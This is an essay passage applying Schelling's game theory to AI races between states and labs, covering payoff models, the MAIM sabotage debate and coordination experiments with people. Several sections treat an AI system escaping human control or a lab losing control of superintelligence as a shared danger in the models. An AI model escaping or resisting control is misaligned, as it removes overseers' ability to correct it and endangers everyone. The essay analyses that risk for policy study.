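# Schelling's mixed-motive games and AI rivalry between states and between labs

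## Schelling's theory of conflict with shared interests

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. Two countries are in such a game when each wants to win a dispute but both would hate to fight a nuclear war over it. So are a union and an employer who both lose money from a strike. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) named these games in *The Strategy of Conflict* and argued that most conflicts are of this kind. He had worked in government and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, and he was mostly thinking of the conflict with the Soviet Union. Analysts now apply his theory to AI because the United States and China, like the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models), compete for the lead while sharing an interest in avoiding a disaster.

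*The Strategy of Conflict* is a work of game theory, the study of choices in which each player's best move depends on what they expect the others to do. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Roger Myerson (2009) credits the book with a fundamental influence on the field. Schelling was less satisfied, writing in a 1980 preface that he had hoped to turn game theorists toward practical problems but that most had stayed at the mathematical frontier.

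### Between pure conflict and pure coordination

Schelling used an old puzzle to distinguish three kinds of game. Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. In pure conflict, Holmes wins if they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins if they get off at the same one. Holmes can protect himself by tossing a coin, because Moriarty can't predict the result. In pure coordination, both men win a prize for choosing the same station, whichever it is. Tossing a coin would then hurt Holmes, because he wants Moriarty to guess his choice. In the mixed-motive game, both still gain by meeting, so each needs the other to predict his choice correctly, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at the other.

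Schelling thought pure conflict was a special case that would arise in international affairs only in a war of extermination. In all other conflicts, "winning" means doing well by one's own values, and an outcome that hurts the rival may hurt the winner too. This idea was not obvious at the time. John Strachey, a Marxist economist who later became a British defence minister, told Schelling that until he read Schelling's book, he had thought conflict and common interest could exist side by side but never as parts of one structure.

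Three simple games recur in this literature. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect. In chicken, each player wants to stand firm if the other will give way and to give way if the other will stand firm, and both do worst when neither gives way.

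The games differ in their equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Leaving aside strategies that mix moves at random, the prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. The stag hunt has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and chicken has one that favours each player. When a game has several equilibria, the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players will reach, and much of Schelling's book is about what else determines it.

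### Tacit bargaining and focal points

Part of his answer is tacit bargaining, in which players reach an understanding through actions and expectations, without explicit agreement. This can work because some outcomes stand out. Players converge on such an outcome, called a focal point, because each expects the others to find it obvious. Schelling tried the idea on acquaintances and other respondents with short questionnaires.

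In one puzzle, people had to meet a partner in New York City without agreeing on a place or time beforehand. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. In another, each person divided $100 into two piles, trying to match a partner's division, and 36 of 41 split it evenly. When asked to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails.

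These are pure coordination problems, but the more informative puzzles added a conflict of interest. In one, two players each wrote down a claim on $100 and got what they claimed only if the two claims added up to no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50. In a second version of heads or tails, player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both said heads, the prizes were reversed if both said tails, and neither got anything if their answers differed. Sixteen of 22 A players chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B players, even though matching on heads paid B less than matching on tails.

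The counts support a weaker conclusion than Schelling's statement that the two groups together did substantially better than chance. If one pairs the answers at random, the players match about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if both sides tossed coins. The A players would average about $1.66 and the B players about $1.25, which is what B players would earn if both sides tossed coins. Heads was therefore a fairly weak focal point, and nearly all of the gain from it went to the A players, whom it favoured.

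Another of Schelling's puzzles suggests that the way a problem is presented affects how people divide a burden. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to propose shares of a $25 tax without talking. Most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details of family size and spending habits, most chose an even split instead. A negotiator who decides which figures are presented can therefore influence the outcome before talks begin.

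This evidence is thin. Schelling called his sample unscientific. No puzzle had more than forty-odd respondents, and some had fewer than ten on each side. He asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central, which may partly explain why they chose it. The puzzles show that people who share a culture can sometimes coordinate without speaking, but they provide little evidence about hostile governments. Later researchers tested this kind of coordination under controlled conditions.

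For governments, Schelling relied on history. His main example was gas in the Second World War. Germany and the Western Allies did not use it against each other on the battlefield, although no wartime negotiation had settled the matter. His claim that nobody used gas is too sweeping, since Japanese forces repeatedly used it against Chinese troops. Schelling argued that the restraint held because "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises many questions about how much, where and against whom. The Korean War stayed within similar limits, including the distinction between atomic weapons and all others. Such a limit is a bright line, meaning that both sides can easily tell whether it has been crossed. A bargainer who is making concessions needs one too. If he has been demanding 60 percent, he can hold firm at 50, but if he drops to 49, his opponent will expect him to keep conceding.

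The explanation is plausible, but it is easier to apply after the event than before, because nearly any line at which a war stopped can be made to look obvious in hindsight. Schelling said that his analysis gave a better idea of where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement, but no estimate of how likely such an agreement was.

### Commitments, threats and promises

Focal points explain how players settle on an outcome that neither has imposed. Schelling also considered players who try to impose one, starting from the paradox that a bargainer can gain by giving up options.

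A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's true limit, so saying "I won't go higher" achieves nothing. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than he thinks the house is worth. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has made a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others believe because the person making it would lose by breaking it or cannot break it.

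Schelling listed several of the trick's weaknesses. The seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet, might not hear of the bet in time, or might already have bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale. Real commitments are usually less clear-cut than a bet. Union leaders, for example, stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders cannot settle for less than they demanded. A government may negotiate under a law that its legislature will not meet in time to change.

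A threat is a commitment to do something one would rather not do if the moment came, such as starting a war over a small encroachment. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, Schelling called the statement a warning. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. To give a warning, the speaker only has to convey his true motives, but to make a threat he has to change them, or appear to.

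Promises matter wherever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat, and they can be as hard to make believable as threats. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve may want to release his victim, and the victim may sincerely want to promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. Threats often need promises too, because "stop or I attack" won't deter someone who expects to be attacked even if he stops. One remedy is to break a large exchange into small steps. If two people each agree to give $1 million to charity on condition that the other does, either may cheat. If they alternate small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and both can see how much future cooperation they would lose by cheating.

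Actions also help because a rival cannot observe how much a government fears a war, and the government cannot prove it by saying so. The government can instead make a sacrifice that an insincere government would refuse to make, which later writers call a costly signal.

Some threats are too terrible to believe, because a country will hardly choose its own destruction to punish a minor offence. Schelling's solution was the threat that leaves something to chance. If one person in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip us both into the water", the other can call his bluff, but if he starts rocking the boat, the danger is real and neither of them fully controls it. A government does something similar when it sends troops into a crisis. False alarms, confusion or a commander's panic might then bring about a general war, even if the government does not intend one and would not be willing to start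 one on purpose.

Schelling described brinkmanship as stepping onto a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, while roped to an opponent. A crisis that ends peacefully is therefore poor evidence that the risk was low, because the two sides may have been lucky. The theory is also hard to check, because nobody can observe the probability of a war that did not happen.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

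A householder goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper that became the book's ninth chapter, Schelling (1958) asked whether this kind of reasoning could lead two rational players into war.

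He gave the situation numbers. The first figure in each cell is the row player's payoff, the second the column player's.

| | Other side holds back | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Attack** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt. Peace is best for both, and a player who is sure the other will hold back has no reason to strike. Schelling added a probability, P, that the other side will attack even though it should not, through accident or madness or because it secretly prefers war. If a successful first strike is worth h (0.5 in the table) and suffering one is worth −h, holding back yields (1 − P) − hP on average. Striking yields h(1 − P), since simultaneous attacks are worth nothing to either side. Holding back is better as long as P is below 1 − h, or 0.5 in the table.

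With a 20 percent risk on each side, both hold back. With an 80 percent risk on each side, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. Both would still prefer mutual restraint, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack even if only one side's risk exceeds the limit, because the other strikes in self-defence and the first, foreseeing this, strikes as well.

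The model does not produce the gradual spiral that the story of the burglar suggests. Thinking about what the other side thinks adds nothing to the danger below the limit, and above the limit war is certain. Schelling found that the spiral requires another factor. One possibility is nervousness, if each man's trembling hand makes the other's tremble more. Another is a government that decides by vote, where rising danger shifts a few votes at a time toward attack.

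The case Schelling worked out most fully was a faulty warning system. A country that fears attack more will usually require less evidence before it responds. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm, which puts its rival in greater danger and gives the rival reason to require less evidence too. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they leave both countries worse off. In some versions of the model, both would do better with no warning systems at all. An agreement to require more evidence before responding is hard to verify, because it depends on how officers will interpret an ambiguous signal, which no inspector can observe in advance.

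The numbers are invented, and the basic model assumes that both sides know each other's P, which real rivals don't. The direction of the result still holds: the more a first strike is worth, the smaller the risk of accident or madness needed to set off a war.

### Arms control between enemies

If the danger comes from the advantage of striking first, the remedy is to protect each side's ability to strike back. Schelling distinguished a balance in which either side can destroy the other from one in which both can do so no matter who attacks first, and only the second is stable. In his December 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he therefore put a force that could survive an attack at or near the top of his list of what the United States needed.

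Schelling used a limit on missile numbers to show how ordinary ideas about disarmament can be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and that a devastating reply requires 100 surviving missiles. If both sides have 100 missiles, a first strike leaves the victim about 50, which is too few to reply devastatingly, whereas if both have 400, it leaves about 200, which is enough. The higher limit is safer in this respect, though if war still broke out, one fought with 800 missiles would be far worse.

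Shared interests also change the value of secrecy. A government that has no plan to attack gains if its rival can see that it has none, which was part of the appeal of President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for aerial inspection. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of an essay from the same period, Schelling (2005) argued that military cooperation with a potential enemy could improve a country's military posture and did not mean renouncing it.

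Schelling and Morton Halperin made this the basis of *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They used the term "arms control" for all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies that aim to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it occurs, or reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. A treaty is one way to do this, but a country also practises arms control when it keeps its bombers off alert, lets its rival see this and waits for the rival to respond in kind, even if the two never discuss it.

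Some of these steps make sense even if the rival does nothing in return. In the surprise-attack model, a country can gain by visibly weakening its own capacity for a first strike, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

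## Theoretical arguments about racing, restraint and sabotage

Whether Schelling's ideas help with AI depends on which game the rivals are playing. People who say that nobody can risk slowing down usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. They may be right, but a modest change in the payoffs produces a different game with different prospects for restraint.

### How a shared danger changes the game

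Suppose two rivals each choose between restraint and racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If both race, each gets 2. Each side gets 1 more by racing than by restraint, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

The game can also include a danger that hurts both sides, such as an AI system that escapes human control. In this example, each side's expected loss from it is 2 if one side races and 2.5 if both do.

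| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each side now does better by showing restraint if the other does, but still does better by racing if the other races, so the game has become a stag hunt. If the other side shows restraint with probability q, the average payoff is 3q − (1 − q) for restraint and 2q − 0.5(1 − q) for racing. Restraint therefore does at least as well as racing when q is at least 1/3.

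That is not a demanding level of trust, but the level required depends heavily on the payoff to a side that restrains alone. If that payoff is −3 instead of −1, q has to be about 71 percent. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium and both sides still like it best, but a government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to restrain will race.

Most of the danger could also come from the second side to race. If the loss is 0.5 when one side races and 3 when both do, the game is chicken, and each side would gain by being the first to commit to racing. Restraint also requires the rivals to agree about the danger. A government that thinks the shared loss is negligible still faces a prisoner's dilemma, so it will race, and a more worried rival who knows this will race too.

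### Racing and pacing over time

In the table each side chooses once, but real developers can change speed at any time and respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled this for two profit-seeking AI companies. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow with the distance above the threshold. Pacing means developing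 at a speed that safety work can match, which here is g. Only the leader's capability creates danger, so a firm that is behind cannot reduce the danger by slowing down.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. When both race, profits therefore grow at α − β, and when both pace, at g(α − β). In the simplest case the hazard is a constant h anywhere above the threshold. If the firms start level on the threshold and discount the future at rate r, the value of each plan, per unit of current profit, is:

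- joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

If r = 0.10, α − β = 0.05 and g = 0.4, pacing is worth 12.5. Racing is worth 16.7 if h is 0.01 but only 10 if h is 0.05. The two plans are worth the same when h is 0.03, which is roughly a 3 percent chance of disaster a year if time is in years.

This compares only joint plans. It does not establish an equilibrium, because each firm controls only its own speed and might gain by abandoning the plan. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives the equilibrium conditions. Lasting joint pacing from the threshold is an equilibrium if the hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), the break-even point of 0.03, but not if it is below. Constant racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is below (1 − g)α, but not if it is above. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria. The upper cutoff is higher because a leader that slows down while its rival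 keeps racing gives up its lead as well as some growth. With α = 0.10 the upper cutoff is 0.06, so at a hazard of 0.05 the firms could end up either racing or pacing. With α = 0.06 it is 0.036, and at the same hazard constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

In the middle region, as in a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a focal point could help there. A threat to race forever if either firm stops pacing can also sustain pacing. But the strategy that sustains pacing does not lead to it from every starting point. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing. In this model, delay therefore makes restraint harder. The firms care about disaster only as lost profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if they took wider social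 losses into account.

The model so far assumes that each firm can see what the other has built, but AI companies have internal models that outsiders cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a new capability becomes visible, and begins to affect profits and risk, only after a lag L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps it if both race from then on. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, α = 0.10 and time in years, their formula gives a maximum lag of 12.5 years at a hazard of 0.05 but about five months at 0.031. Secrecy does most harm when the advantage of pacing is small. One remedy is to place an outside evaluator inside the company, and Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator.

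Transparency has more complicated effects in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model in which a firm that stops can never restart and the risk disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop once the risk outweighs the profit from going on. If they find out slowly, each would rather stop second, and racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. If the firms think it too likely that the rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, since its rival will soon notice and follow, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in detection can therefore destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and a further improvement can restore it.

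The difference between the two models matters for policy because a reversible slowdown is easier to offer than a permanent exit. A firm that slows down can speed up again if no other firm slows down.

### Models of rivalry between states

In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two countries would accelerate towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important tasks. In their model, the country that gets there first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a probability x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

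Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared cost c, and a stag hunt if c is larger. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the threshold for c is 2. The model assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so racing is always the best reply to racing, however terrible the disaster. A different assumption about c could change this result, as the first payoff table shows.

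Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly between caution and acceleration until AGI arrives. A threat to accelerate forever after one defection can then keep the countries cautious, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and that joint caution leaves them better off in the meantime than joint acceleration. The threat is a weak deterrent if AGI could arrive at any moment, because there may be no later rounds in which to carry it out.

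*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful model. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, could serve each state's own interest. In the model, two states each race or pause, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured relative to the benefit of winning safely. The paper's formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty it plots. A mutual pause is stable once C reaches about 1.6, but pausing against a rival who races makes sense only once C reaches about 8.9. Between these values the game is a stag hunt. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races because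 it sees a chance to overtake.

These thresholds look low for a disaster that might include human extinction, but the model makes pausing very attractive because one state still wins the contest, without risk, when both pause. A real moratorium would postpone the prize for everyone, perhaps for decades, so a state that values early victory would find it less appealing. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence in October 2025.

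Their winner-takes-all case helps with the claim that a decisive first-mover advantage leaves rivals with little shared interest. The weaker form of the claim is that a country that pauses alone will fall behind, which is equally true in a stag hunt. The stronger form is that whoever gets superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, which would bring the rivalry close to Schelling's pure conflict. But if the winner might lose control of the superintelligence, both sides can lose even though only one can win. A big prize therefore removes the shared interest only if the risk of disaster is also small, or the rivals believe it is.

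In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) lets each country attack its rival's programme, a move the other models leave out. In his one-shot game, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. New weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds accumulating risks from the technology itself.

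### Sabotage as a deterrent

Root treats sabotage as a failure of cooperation, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) tries to make the threat of sabotage a source of restraint. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore try to disable the project first. The three writers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

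The United States and China can each threaten the other's AI projects. Possible attacks range from covertly degrading a training run to destroying a data centre. The trigger is a bid for AI dominance, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the standoff would arise by itself, but that states would need to maintain it by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities, and developing ways to check on each other's projects.

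The first set of payoffs, which leaves out the shared danger, shows how this might work. Racing alone earns 4 and mutual restraint earns 3. Suppose the rival would wreck a racer's project with probability s, leaving the racer with 1. Racing alone then earns 4 − 3s on average, which is less than 3 once s is above 1/3. If the rival would rather attack than lose the race, it is giving a warning in Schelling's sense, which should be easier to believe than a promise of nuclear retaliation.

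The threat of sabotage fails to deter a state from racing if being sabotaged would leave it no worse off than holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that a state that halts its programme loses it anyway, so it might as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection and would have a reason to choose less dangerous methods. They thereby concede that the threat may slow a racer without stopping it. A better answer is that a state can hold back by avoiding only autonomous AI research, which lets it keep the rest of its AI industry and so gives it something to lose.

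Analysts also disagree about whether the attacks are feasible. Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja pointed to weak security at the labs, fragile chip supply chains and data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Ruining one large training run is much easier than destroying a country's AI industry, but it only delays a state that can rebuild and try again.

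### What the saboteur can see

A state has to detect a bid for dominance before it can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this would be hard. Satellites and spies can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are hard to observe. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its US rivals. AI development is spread across many laboratories, some breakthroughs may be sudden, and a spy checking for danger looks much like one stealing secrets. A state could miss a bid for dominance, or mistake a new cloud-computing service for one and attack it.

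Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict but said this was true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections, since nobody sets up verification without a strong reason. It might, or it might lead states to hide their projects, as Arnold fears, and neither side has much evidence about which response is more likely.

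Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* makes the related complaint that MAIM has no bright line, unlike nuclear deterrence, where the line is a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that autonomous AI research is a usable line and that deterrence can work without an exact one. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, they said, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a rival might be unsure whether a laboratory had crossed the line, because a laboratory can hand its research over to AI gradually and out of sight.

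Even a visible line might come too late for rivals to respond. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis worried that the step from autonomous research to superintelligence might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja said most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier lines if necessary.

Uncertainty about the line and about the rival's progress gives both sides a reason to strike early. Rehman and colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and Arnold described a spiral much like the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that these fears exist anyway and that agreed steps of escalation would calm them. They have a point about the fears, but Schelling's remedy was to make a first strike less rewarding, and one of their proposals does the opposite.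 They want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation, which would keep those projects easy to destroy and so make them better targets for a first strike.

For this reason Mazarr said that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic of secure retaliation. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each protect its own and stay close enough to the lead to avoid panic. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance would bring total dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or limiting its pace. But nobody can stop a secure AI programme by force. If the main danger is that a state loses control of its own system, protecting data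 centres against sabotage removes a possible last resort.

### What carries over from nuclear strategy

Hendrycks and Khoja said that critics were wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, because MAIM rests on pre-emption and needs no retaliation. They suggested that American action against Iran's nuclear programme was a fairer comparison. If so, the long nuclear peace between the superpowers is poor evidence for MAIM. Objections about secure retaliation or identifying the attacker then count only against the nuclear analogy, because Schelling's general theory requires neither.

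The difficulty of seeing AI progress also hampers tacit bargaining, which depends on moves that the other side can observe. A company that quietly slows an internal project sends its rivals no signal. Schelling knew this problem from warning systems and from agreements that no inspector could check, and Fudenberg and Koh's lag is a precise version of it. His theory can describe rivals who cannot see each other well, but many of the ways it offers to achieve restraint become harder to use.

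States are also not single players. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections and other domestic contests may pull a government away from its long-term interest. This is a problem for any two-player table, nuclear or not. Schelling's own examples included union leaders constrained by their members and governments that decide by vote, so his theory can accommodate divided players, but they make it less simple. Washington might want to pace while an American company races, and a promise from Washington is only as credible as its control over that company.

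AI could cause a disaster without anyone deciding to attack, and this difference weakens the nuclear analogy more than any other. In a nuclear crisis the main danger is what the enemy may do, whereas a laboratory that succeeds too fast could lose control of its own system and harm both its own country and its rival's. This danger strengthens the case for calling AI rivalry a mixed-motive game, since it gives enemies a common loss to avoid. But neither side can switch the danger on or off as a threat, and the two sides may disagree about how large it is.

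That disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has measured the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers' beliefs. The cost c in the RAND model, the hazard h and the numbers in the payoff table are all assumptions. The models can still show what a conclusion depends on. In the pacing example, anyone who thinks joint racing is better for the companies has to believe that the hazard is below 0.03, and others can ask them to justify that belief.

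Mutual racing is an equilibrium of both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so the common inference that two racing rivals must be in a prisoner's dilemma is invalid. To tell the two games apart, one would have to know what each side would do if it were confident that the other would hold back.

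## Experiments with people, language models and learning agents

In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs, which nobody has measured in real AI rivalry, and watch how the players act. So far the players have been volunteers playing for small sums, language models, and programs that learn by trial and error, not governments or AI companies. The results with people and language models are evidence about how individuals and those models handle a mixed-motive game. The models' behaviour matters in its own right if governments or companies let them advise in a crisis or negotiate on their behalf.

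### Focal points under controlled conditions

Schelling's questionnaires showed that people readily find the obvious choice in the easiest case, where they gain equally from every way of matching. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes this result as widely replicated. Rivals are seldom in this situation, because they usually prefer different outcomes.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how much players' interests must differ before they stop coordinating on an obvious choice. In one game, people imagined that they and a random University of Chicago student were each picking one of two Chicago skyscrapers. In one version both players earned the same wherever they met, and in another each earned slightly more at a different building. Players often coordinated on the obvious choice when payoffs were equal, but even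 a minute difference made them less drawn to it, and many pairs failed to match.

In Schelling's heads-or-tails game with prizes of $3 and $2, his respondents matched about 58 percent of the time. If players instead ignored the words "heads" and "tails" and chose at random, with odds that left the other player indifferent between the two sides, they would match 48 percent of the time. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found matching rates close to this kind of random play in games with unequal payoffs. Raising the stakes improved coordination when payoffs were equal but not when they were unequal, so higher stakes may not be enough to get rivals to coordinate.

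Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead. A player who expects their partner to choose the partner's favourite option may choose it too. If the partner reasons the same way, each chooses the other's favourite and they fail to coordinate.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, had pairs of players separately claim valuable objects without talking. Some games included cues that linked an object to one player but did not affect its value. These cues were powerful focal points and made the outcomes more efficient. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, likewise found that players were more likely to claim discs near them than discs far away, although some players whom the layout favoured did not use that advantage.

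Fairness seems to matter more than layout when players can talk. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) had players negotiate against a deadline. In some games, the layout pointed to an unequal or wasteful division. The players tended strongly to agree on divisions that wasted nothing and were as equal as possible.

For rivals of unequal strength, conflict of interest is a bigger obstacle to finding a focal point than inequality. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The pizza night game*, studied the two separately. If one player gets 6 and the other 3 wherever they meet, for example, the payoffs are unequal but the players' interests don't conflict. Isoni and colleagues found that inequality of this sort did not stop players from using focal points, and that conflict of interest was the main barrier.

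By this reasoning, the United States and China could agree on a limit on AI development even if one gained much more from it than the other, provided both preferred it to the other limits on offer. Agreement would be harder if the leader wanted to cap computing power in proportion to what each side already had, while the other wanted the same cap for both. Either rule is simple enough to be a focal point, but they favour different sides.

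Governments also have to guess how much a rival values each outcome. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) found that hiding the conflict of interest did not lead players to simply follow the obvious cue. Players who knew only their own payoffs could not ignore them, and the cues had little effect on coordination.

### People in an AI race

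Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival technology companies. In each round, both players simultaneously choose either safe development, which advances their company 1 step, or unsafe development, which advances it 1.5. The game has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Each round also pays both players 1 unit if both are safe and 2 units if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 units and the other gets 0.6. The company ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies share the prize.

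The winner may then lose everything. The chance is the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Tied companies face this risk too, but a company that loses the race does not, however often it chose unsafe development.

If each player makes the same choice in every round, the formulas in the study give these average payoffs:

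| Cap on the risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| **90%** | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

With a cap of 10 percent, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the other player does, and both players do slightly better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. With a cap of 60 or 90 percent, the payoffs in the table form a stag hunt. Real players could vary their choices, however, which makes safety harder to sustain. Suppose a player chooses unsafe development once in nine rounds against a rival who never does. Even with the 90 percent cap, the chance of losing everything is only 10 percent, and the average payoff is about 99 instead of 59 because a narrow lead is worth a lot in this game.

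Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338 players in 172 pairs. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time with the 10 percent cap and 56 percent of the time with both the 60 and 90 percent caps, so the planned comparison between the two higher caps showed no effect. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict unsafe play either.

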